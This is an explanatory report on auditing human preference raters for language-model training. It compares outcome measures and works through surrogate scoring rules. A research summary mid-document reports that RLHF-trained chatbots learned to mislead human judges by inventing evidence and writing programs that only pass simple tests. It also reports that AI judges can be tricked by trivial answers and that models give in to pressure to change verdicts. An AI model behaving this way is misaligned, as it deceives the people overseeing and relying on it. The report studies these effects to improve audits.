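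Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that a pair that helps one model can harm another, so a rater might look useful in one project and harmful in the next without changing how they work. They also found that continuing to train on the pairs with the most helpful scores led to overfitting, and that pairs with middling scores worked best. Calculating the scores for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on a small model, although Min and colleagues' compressed version handled 100,000 pairs in about eleven hours.

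Influence functions mainly measure agreement with the people who chose the trusted pairs. Min and colleagues could find a bias towards length because they built the trusted set to favour concise answers. If the set had favoured length, the same method would have flagged the raters who ignored it. Fifty trusted pairs were enough in their tests, so an expert could review each one carefully, but the pairs had to resemble the training data. When they came from a different dataset, the figure for detecting length bias fell from 80% to 62%.

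### Answers that a test can check

An auditor can check code by running its tests, and a mathematics answer by comparing it with the known result. When only one answer in a pair is right, the auditor can tell immediately whether the rater picked it. These pairs work like golden questions whose answers come from such checks instead of from other people's choices.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used known answers to measure how well people judge a chatbot's answers before and after its RLHF training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups said whether they thought each one was correct, a slightly different task from choosing between two answers.

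| Task | Change in human approval after training | Human error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on public votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% |

The share of correct answers barely increased. With the reward model built for the task, people approved 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%. The trained model had learned to invent or select evidence for its answers, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

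Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the set-up caused much of this effect. The training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model didn't receive the story at all. With little chance of learning to answer correctly, the chatbot learned to sound convincing. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval can encourage a model to mislead people.

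Their criticism doesn't change the fact that people approved those wrong answers, whatever made the answers persuasive. People's error rates rose when the answers came from a different model, which is the important result for an auditor. A company that compares raters in this way should give them all answers from the same model. Otherwise, it may blame a rater for errors that occurred because one model was more persuasive than another.

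Wen and colleagues also used known answers to check individuals. They verified people's skills from their error rates on practice examples, and paid $3 for each correct verdict on a story question and $1.50 for each wrong one. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) examines a company's larger programme for rating search results in music, video and app stores, where human auditors, rather than known answers, determined which judgements were wrong. A statistical model built to predict these errors gave a wrong judgement a higher risk score than a right one 70% of the time. Raters' past performance was among the useful predictors, so a rater's record seems to carry over to new work to some extent, as any audit has to assume.

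Automatic tests also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi found that mathematics checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while code tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs. In *TinyV* (2025), 38.5% of 226,000 answers that a mathematics checker had rejected were correct. The checker had most often rejected them because of differences in wording, formatting or notation. For 28.5% of tasks sampled from a widely used code benchmark, an attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

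These mistakes do little harm when one answer is right and the other is wrong. If the checker rejects both answers, the auditor only loses a pair. The checker reverses the verdict only if it rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one. The mistakes do more harm when both answers are right and the checker rejects one because of its format.

Suppose that half of a rater's mathematics pairs contain two correct answers and a quarter contain only one. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. If its mistakes are independent, it will accept one answer and reject the other in 18.6% of the pairs with two correct answers (2 × 0.104 × 0.896) and 89.6% of the pairs with one. Both answers will be correct in about 29% of the pairs it splits this way. A rater who always recognises a correct answer, and picks at random between two of them, would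 agree with the checker on 85% of the split pairs. Agreement would rise to 100% if the rater chose between correct answers by favouring the format the checker accepts, and fall to 71% if the rater avoided that format.

Preference raters judge more than correctness. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared people's overall scores for answers with the errors they had identified. Refusing to answer affected the scores most, while factual errors and inconsistency affected them much less. A test of correctness can therefore reveal something that raters tend to neglect, but it can't assess tone or clarity, rank two correct answers, or compare two poems.

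### What users do and report later

User behaviour can serve as an outcome measure for more kinds of conversation. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes reward models trained to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or ask for a different reply. In a 30-day trial, using both signals increased the number of users who kept returning by 30% compared with no reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart emoji users can attach to an answer, partly because it was associated with long-term use of the chatbot.

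Both projects used the signals to train models. To audit a rater, a company would have to show users the same answers the rater compared, with enough users per answer to measure the difference. Otherwise the rater affects users only through the reward model and the chatbot, and the company would again have to separate one rater's contribution from everyone else's.

Continued use is also a doubtful measure of quality, because people may return to a chatbot that flatters or entertains them. Chandna and colleagues note that production systems have already learned to mislead people because they were optimised for users' feedback.

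Asking people after they have learned the consequences should reduce this problem. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called hindsight simulation. A user gets advice from a shopping chatbot and decides what to buy. The user judges the advice after an AI model simulates the outcome, such as finding that the television doesn't have the required resolution.

Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback, then tested them with 200 people. They scored usefulness as 0 if the person bought nothing, −1 if the person bought an unsuitable item, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid.

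| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users first rated both chatbots almost the same, although one led to far more regret. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those first ratings had no significant correlation with usefulness. An audit that relied on users' immediate satisfaction would have missed the difference in regret.

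Liang and colleagues used hindsight feedback from an AI model for training, not for auditing raters. A company could adapt the method by recording a rater's choice, showing the likely consequences of each answer, and asking again. Raters who often changed their minds would be poor at foreseeing consequences. The company would have to subtract the changes raters would make if simply asked twice, and any mistake in the simulation would count against the rater. The shopping task was also unusually suitable, because each user had a stated requirement that an item either met or didn't. Many preference pairs, such as two poems on the same subject, have no consequences to simulate.

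People can also be unreliable when explaining their own choices. Wu asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers and then give their reasons. In 200 cases, the page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants failed to notice 91% of the time. One praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors. If a company asks people afterwards why they liked an answer, they may fluently explain a choice they never made.

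### An AI judge or an existing reward model

An AI model can label nearly any preference pair in seconds, and an auditor can compare its label directly with the rater's choice. Companies can do this without collecting new data. Researchers have gone further in applying this measure to preference raters than they have with any other, since Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to choose their golden questions.

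An AI judge's errors are less random than those of a careless person. In the studies Gupta and Joshi review, AI judges usually approve too many answers. One approved 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Exceptions include a reward model that approved only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. AI judges could also be tricked into approving an answer that contained only a single symbol or an opening phrase that sounds like the start of careful reasoning. On average, these tricks worked 80.6% of the time on Llama-3-70B, an older open model, and 6.0% on OpenAI's o1.

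AI judges also have more trouble with answers from stronger models. One judge correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. An AI judge could therefore be a reasonable check on raters who compare weak answers, but a poor check on raters who compare answers from the latest models, where companies most need help.

AI judges can also favour answers written by their own model, so a rater who correctly preferred the other answer in a pair could look mistaken.

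Asking several AI judges helps less than one would expect, because their errors are correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the formula for correlated raters gives 9 / (1 + 8ρ) = 2, so ρ is about 0.44. Disagreeing with all nine judges is therefore closer to disagreeing with two independent ones.

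The auditor should also avoid telling the judge what the rater chose. Wu asked 15 AI models to pick the better of two answers and then explicitly pressured them to change their minds. The median model did so 91% of the time. A judge that knows the rater's choice might endorse it, particularly if the question suggests that it should.

Ordinary mistakes can also go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the dataset of AI verdicts that some of the golden-question research used. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, so an auditor who had used the original scores would have marked raters against the wrong answer in those examples.

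As with golden questions, an existing reward model tends to favour raters who share the tastes of the people whose preferences it was trained on, and an AI judge tends to favour raters who copy a chatbot.

### How the five measures compare

| Measure | Delay | Link to one rater | Ordinary pairs covered | Likely direction of bias | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the trained model | Until training and testing finish | Very weak | All, but only as a group | Towards the tastes of whoever scores the model | Evaluating models and datasets |
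| Influence functions or leaving out a rater | Until training finishes, plus hours or more of computing | One choice or one rater, approximately | Those similar to the trusted pairs | Towards the tastes of whoever chose the trusted pairs | Finding suspect choices; auditing simulated raters |
| Answers that a test can check | Seconds or minutes | Direct | Few outside code, mathematics and factual questions | Towards standard formats in mathematics and programs that only pass the tests in code | Training and evaluating models; screening and paying human judges |
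| Users' later behaviour or reports | Seconds for a reaction, days or months for consequences | Direct only if users receive the answers the rater compared | Many for reactions, few for consequences | Towards flattery and optimism, less so in hindsight | Training and evaluating models |
| AI judge or existing reward model | Seconds | Direct | Nearly all | Towards its own output, persuasive answers and earlier raters' tastes | Training and evaluating models; choosing golden questions for raters |

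## Scoring raters against an outcome measure that is itself biased

Every outcome measure for preference raters has errors, and most are biased in a particular direction. An auditor can still use one to score raters if its error rate is known and its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. Estimating the error rate takes careful checking, but making sure that the errors are unrelated is much harder. If they are related, a poor rater can get a perfect score.

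The mathematics comes from research on forecasting, where organisers often want to score people long before anyone knows what happened.

### Proxy scoring rules

A common way to score a forecast is the quadratic rule. If someone gives an event a probability of y, then

score = 1 − (y − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rule is strictly proper, which means that reporting the true probability gives a higher average score than reporting anything else. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the outcome with a proxy that is available at once, such as an average of many people's forecasts. The expected penalty is then

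(y − average value of the proxy)² + variance of the proxy.

Random error in the proxy worsens every forecaster's expected score by the same amount, because the proxy's variance doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports. Bias does more harm because forecasters then score best by reporting the proxy's average value instead of the true probability. Witkowski and colleagues prove that the quadratic proxy rule is strictly proper only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning its average value equals the true probability.

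In one example, an event has a true probability of 0.70 and two people forecast 0.79 and 0.60. Leaving out the variance, an unbiased proxy gives them penalties of 0.0081 and 0.0100, so the more accurate forecast scores better. If the proxy averages 0.65 instead, the penalties become 0.0196 and 0.0025, and the less accurate forecast scores much better. A reward model or a user's approval is probably biased, so this method is a poor fit for preference raters.

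### Surrogate scoring rules

Liu, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, allow the stand-in to be biased, provided that its error rates are known. Let y be the true result, either 1 or 0, and let z be the result according to the measure. The two error rates are

e₁ = P(z = 0 when y = 1) and e₀ = P(z = 1 when y = 0).

Let S(p, y) be the score that a person's report p would earn if the auditor knew the truth. The surrogate score is

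- [(1 − e₀) S(p, 1) − e₁ S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) when z = 1;
- [(1 − e₁) S(p, 0) − e₀ S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) when z = 0.

Suppose the true result is 1. The first line applies with probability 1 − e₁ and the second with probability e₁. In the average, the coefficient of S(p, 0) is −(1 − e₁)e₁ + e₁(1 − e₁), which is zero. The coefficient of S(p, 1), before dividing by the denominator, is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀, which simplifies to 1 − e₀ − e₁ and cancels the denominator. The average surrogate score is therefore S(p, 1), the score the person would have earned against the truth. The same steps give S(p, 0) when the true result is 0.

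The formula fails if e₀ + e₁ = 1, because the measure's result is then unrelated to the true result. The formula also assumes that the measure's error rates don't depend on what the person reports. Liu, Wang and Chen state this as a condition that the measure and the person's information are independent given the true result.

### The correction for preference pairs

A rater picks an answer instead of giving a probability, so S can be 1 for picking the better answer and 0 for picking the worse one. If the company shuffles the order of the answers, a single error rate e is enough. A rater with accuracy a matches the measure when both are right or both are wrong:

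match = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

Rearranging gives

accuracy = (match − e) / (1 − 2e).

With e = 0.2, a rater who matches the measure on 74% of pairs is 90% accurate, and one who matches it on 56% is 60% accurate. The surrogate formula gives the same result. It assigns 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 points to each match and −0.2/0.6 = −0.33 points to each mismatch, and a rater's average score equals their accuracy.

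The correction spreads the raters' scores further apart but doesn't change their order, as long as the company scores all the raters against the same measure with the same error rate. A company that only wants a ranking can skip it. The correction matters when the company sets a pass mark or scores different raters against different measures.

A poor measure makes the corrected score less precise. Liu, Wang and Chen prove that the variance of a surrogate score contains the factor 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁)². For a rater who is 90% accurate and has judged 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points at e = 0.2 and 7.8 points at e = 0.4. The auditor would need about eleven times as many pairs at e = 0.4 to match the precision at e = 0.2. A wrong estimate of e also biases the score. If the true value is 0.2, an auditor who believes it is 0.15 will estimate the same rater's accuracy at 84%,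 and one who believes it is 0.25 will estimate it at 98%.

### When the rater and the measure make the same mistakes

In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the longer answer is the worse one in 20. Rater A always picks the longer answer and C always picks the better one. Suppose the outcome measure also always scores the longer answer higher, so e = 0.2. A new rater D, not the careful D from that example, is wrong on those 20 pairs and on 20 others.

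| Rater | Pairs the rater gets wrong | Matches with the measure | True accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | None | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| A | The 20 on which length misleads | 100 | 80% | 133% |
| D | The same 20 and 20 others | 80 | 60% | 100% |

The formula gives the correct score for C, although C disagrees with the measure on a fifth of the pairs. A's score of 133% is impossible, so an auditor would know that an assumption had failed, but could not tell this from D's score. C and D match the measure equally often, so any formula based only on the match rate would give the best rater and the worst the same score.

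The size of the error depends on how often the rater and the measure are wrong together. If b is the share of pairs on which both are wrong, then match = a − e + 2b, and

corrected accuracy = a + 2 × [b − (1 − a)e] / (1 − 2e).

The term in square brackets is the share of pairs on which the rater and the measure are both wrong, minus the share expected by chance. D and the measure are both wrong on 20% of pairs, while chance would give 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. The excess of 12 points adds 2 × 0.12/0.6 = 40 points to D's score. Each point of excess adds 3.3 points at e = 0.2 and ten at e = 0.4, so even a small excess can seriously inflate a rater's score when the measure is poor.

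The bracket can also be negative. A rater who is wrong on 20 pairs that the measure gets right is as accurate as A, but receives a corrected score of 67%. An auditor can therefore use a biased outcome measure, but must know its error rate and have some reason to think that its errors are unrelated to the rater's.

### Correcting for a bias that the auditor can name

An auditor can remove some shared biases by using the two error rates in the surrogate formula. Suppose a milder measure is wrong on 5% of pairs in which the longer answer is better and on 30% of pairs in which the shorter answer is better. Over the 100 pairs it makes ten mistakes, so e = 0.1. Rater A matches it on 82 pairs, and the simple correction gives (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 90%, which is ten points too high.

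The auditor can avoid this by labelling the answers "longer" and "shorter" instead of "first" and "second". With e₁ = 0.05 and e₀ = 0.30, rater A earns 0.70/0.65 = 1.08 points when the measure favours the longer answer and loses 0.30/0.65 = 0.46 when it favours the shorter one. Over 82 pairs of the first kind and 18 of the second, A averages 0.80 points, which equals A's true accuracy of 80%. The auditor needs to know only the two error rates, not which answer is better in every pair.

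If the measure always favours length, the two rates are 0 and 1, so the denominator is zero and the formula gives no score. This is correct, because the auditor could learn just as much by counting words. Relabelling cannot correct a bias that nobody has thought of, and any other error that the rater and the measure share will still distort the result.

### Tests on real forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues tested their proxy rule on the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence agencies. Their proxy was the average forecast, pushed towards 0 or 1 (an average of 70% becomes 84%). They took 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common and tried to identify the better forecaster in each pair. With 30 questions and the real outcomes, the ordinary quadratic rule picked the better forecaster an estimated 82% of the time. The proxy rule did so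 73% of the time without using any outcomes.

Witkowski and colleagues calculated the 73% with the same correction that applies to raters. The proxy's choice agreed 65% of the time with a choice based on the outcomes of 30 other questions, which was wrong an estimated 18% of the time. The corrected figure is therefore (0.65 − 0.18)/(1 − 2 × 0.18) = 0.73. Using different questions for the two choices makes it more plausible that their errors are unrelated. Witkowski and colleagues think the proxy fell short because it is slightly biased. With four questions or fewer, it did slightly better than the real outcomes, presumably because a single outcome is very noisy.

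Liu, Wang and Chen had to find both a measure and its error rates in the forecasts themselves. Their measure for each person is an answer drawn from the forecast of another participant, chosen at random. To estimate its error rates, they count how often one participant answers 1, how often two both do, and how often three all do. If π is the share of questions whose true answer is 1, the expected frequencies are

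- one participant: π(1 − e₁) + (1 − π)e₀;
- two participants: π(1 − e₁)² + (1 − π)e₀²;
- three participants: π(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − π)e₀³.

The organisers can solve the three equations for the three unknowns only if they know whether π is above or below one half. Otherwise they couldn't tell honest answers from everyone reporting the opposite. Shuffled preference pairs have π at exactly one half, so a company would have to assume that its raters usually do better than guessing. It could also add pairs with known answers to move π away from one half, as *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) suggests.

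On 14 sets of human forecasts, the surrogate scores tracked people's true scores well, with a correlation above 0.8 on nine of the sets. Of the people in the top tenth by surrogate score, 40% were also in the top tenth by true quadratic score, four times what chance would give. When Liu, Wang and Chen kept only four or five forecasts per question, the correlations fell but stayed above 0.5 on more than half of the sets. Most rating projects collect fewer than four choices per pair.

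The surrogate scores also made people look better than they were, with penalties about 20% too low, as one would expect if forecasters share some mistakes. An earlier comparison by Liu and Chen found a similar result. Across seven sets of judgements, no estimated error rate was higher than the true one.

| Questions | True error rates (e₁, e₀) | Estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|
| US state capitals, first group | 0.53, 0.23 | 0.51, 0.19 |
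| General knowledge | 0.49, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.31 |
| Skin lesions | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.13, 0.29 |
| Art prices, first group | 0.26, 0.67 | 0.23, 0.59 |
| Art prices, second group | 0.13, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.57 |

For skin lesions, the factor 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁) should have been 3.6 but came out as 1.7. Like the Dawid-Skene model, the method treats shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. It did detect how often people were wrong about one kind of artwork, which is impressive, but an auditor who needs a trustworthy error rate should get it from a source other than the raters.

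Across the 14 datasets in Wang and colleagues' study, averaging only the people with the best peer-based scores usually gave better forecasts than averaging everyone. It gave worse forecasts in the first group that judged art prices, where ten of the 20 people were selected. The selected people had an average penalty of 0.52 to 0.54, depending on which peer-based score was used, compared with 0.47 for the whole group and 0.50 for answering 50% every time. Selection helped in the second art group. The groups' true error rates may explain the difference. They add up to 0.93 in the first group, close to the value of 1 at which answers carry no information, but only 0.74 in the second.

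The most ambitious use of surrogate scores so far is *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), which asked people to forecast whether social science findings would hold up if someone repeated the study. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted confidence scores for about 3,000 publications, but other teams would repeat only about 250 studies, with a delay of a year. The organisers used surrogate scores to award prizes every month, and participation rose.

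It is unknown whether the prizes went to the right people. The organisers say they can't claim to have found the real best experts. When they weighted the survey answers by surrogate score, the results correlated strongly with prices in a market where participants bet on the same findings. But the market drew on the same pool of people, so a mistake common among them could have affected both the survey results and the market prices. In earlier projects, similar markets predicted 73% of 104 replications correctly, so market prices are a useful but imperfect measure.

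Scoring people by a proxy for the true outcome may also affect how hard they try. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews two experiments with different results. In one, scoring by proxy improved people's forecasts of rare events about as much as scoring by real outcomes did. In the other, people predicted the box-office revenue of Australian films and earned more if they were close to the median answer. They beat random guessing, but were much more accurate on other questions where their reward depended on the true revenue. It isn't clear how well they understood the median-based reward. Neither experiment involved preference raters.

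### Looking for shared errors

A small set of carefully verified pairs gives the most direct check. The company draws pairs at random and has experts determine which answer is better, using time and tools the raters didn't have, for example by running the code or reading the cited source. The results show the measure's error rate and whether a rater's errors coincide with the measure's. If the errors are unrelated, the rater should be wrong equally often whether the measure is right or wrong. D is wrong on 25% of the pairs the measure gets right and 100% of the pairs it gets wrong.

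Fifty verified pairs, including about ten that the measure got wrong, would probably be enough to expose D. A weaker link between a rater's errors and the measure's errors takes more pairs to detect. If a rater is wrong 40% of the time when the measure is wrong and 20% of the time when it is right, the auditor needs about 380 verified pairs to detect the difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss. Every rater can judge the same pairs, so the experts' work doesn't grow with the number of raters, but the company has to hide these pairs as carefully as golden questions.

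Verified pairs can also replace the assumption altogether:

accuracy = match on all pairs + (share right − match) on verified pairs.

For D this gives 80% + (60% − 80%) = 60%, and for A it gives 100% + (80% − 100%) = 80%. Both are correct, whatever errors the rater and the measure share. The gain in precision is modest. If D has judged many thousands of pairs and 100 are verified, the standard error is about 4 points, compared with 5 points from the verified pairs alone. A measure that was wrong only 5% of the time would reduce it to about 2 points.

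The verified pairs have to be a random sample, or the audit will have the same problem with missing outcomes as studies of peer review. A company may still check some kinds of pair more often than others if it weights the results. The Replication Markets team planned a similar weighting for a market where each study had a known chance of being repeated. Bets on a study with a 5% chance would pay out twenty times as much if it was repeated, so that forecasters had no reason to neglect studies unlikely to be chosen. A company that verifies a fifth of its coding pairs and a twentieth of the rest should count each verified coding pair five times and each of the others twenty times.

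Where verification is too expensive, the auditor can compare several measures with different biases. Against a second measure that is also wrong on 20% of pairs, but at random, D would match on 56% of pairs and score 60%. The gap between this score and D's 100% against the first measure shows that at least one of the scores is wrong, but not which one. The measures have to be of different kinds. Two AI judges are a poor choice because nine of them were found to be worth about two independent votes. Combining an AI judge with code tests, or with reports from users who have seen the consequences, would be more informative.

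A company can also test for a suspected bias by building pairs of answers that are balanced on the relevant feature. If both answers are about the same length and equally confident in tone, neither length nor tone can affect which one the rater or the measure favors. If a rater scores much lower on balanced pairs than on ordinary ones, a bias shared with the measure has probably been raising the rater's score. Balanced pairs may be harder for everyone, so the auditor should compare the drop with other raters' drops. Matching length is easy, but matching tone usually means rewriting an answer, which could change its quality.

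Splitting the results by topic catches a different mistake, which is using one average error rate for topics where the measure's accuracy differs. Suppose the measure is wrong on 10% of coding pairs and 30% of personal advice pairs, and the company uses the average of 20% for both. Two raters are each 90% accurate, but one judges only code and the other only advice. They match the measure on 82% and 66% of pairs, and correcting for a 20% error rate gives them scores of 103% and 77%. With a separate error rate for each topic, both would score 90%.

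### Careful raters with minority tastes

Splitting the results by rater group can show whether an audit is treating a difference in taste as a lack of skill. Suppose most users like blunt advice and a minority like gentle advice. The two groups favour the same answer in 70 of 100 pairs and opposite answers in the other 30. The outcome measure follows the majority's taste, apart from random errors on 10% of pairs.

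A careful rater with the majority's taste matches the measure on 90 pairs and has a corrected score of 100%. An equally careful rater with the minority's taste matches it on 63 of the 70 shared pairs and 3 of the 30 disputed ones, for a corrected score of (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 70%. A majority rater who guesses on 60% of pairs would also score 70%. With a pass mark of 80%, the company would dismiss the careful minority rater and keep a majority rater who guesses on a third of pairs.

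The correction can't help because "accuracy" here means agreement with the majority's taste. Liu, Wang and Chen say their method can work without an objective truth, but only if people's judgements are related through a single hidden quality, such as how well written an essay is. Two groups with different tastes break that condition. A referee who is good at recognising merit in unfashionable work would have the same problem in an audit based on citations.

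A score of 70% is fair if the rater's job is to apply the designers' rules and those rules call for bluntness. If the job is to represent the users, the audit removes the people who supply the missing view. The damage can also build up. If a fifth of raters have the minority taste, disputed pairs split 80 to 20, and a reward model trained on everyone's choices fits a reward gap of about 1.4. Once the audit has removed those raters, the data contain no disagreement, and training will widen the gap as far as it can. If the company then uses this reward model as its next outcome measure, any remaining minority raters will score even lower.

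A self-consistency check can separate the two raters. If a careful person repeats 95% of their choices, the minority rater will also repeat 95%, while the majority rater who guesses on 60% of pairs will repeat about 68%. The company can also compare scores across types of questions. Raters who match code tests as often as everyone else but score lower on personal advice are more likely to have different tastes than to be careless.

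Another approach, an older payment rule called Bayesian Truth Serum, asks raters to predict what other people will choose and rewards answers that turn out to be more popular than predicted. Liu and Chen note that it can reward honest answers even from people who believe they are in the minority. In their tests, its scores generally didn't reflect who was most accurate, though they caution that the comparison may not be entirely fair. The rule may therefore be better at encouraging minority raters to answer honestly than at identifying careful ones.

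A company can look for such groups among raters who often disagree with the measure but agree with one another on the same pairs, which raters who guess would not do. Raters who always pick the shorter answer would also agree with one another, so someone still has to read a sample of the disputed pairs and judge whether the group's choices make sense. The company can't rely on background information alone to find these groups, since demographic and psychological traits explained very little of the disagreement in PluriHarms.
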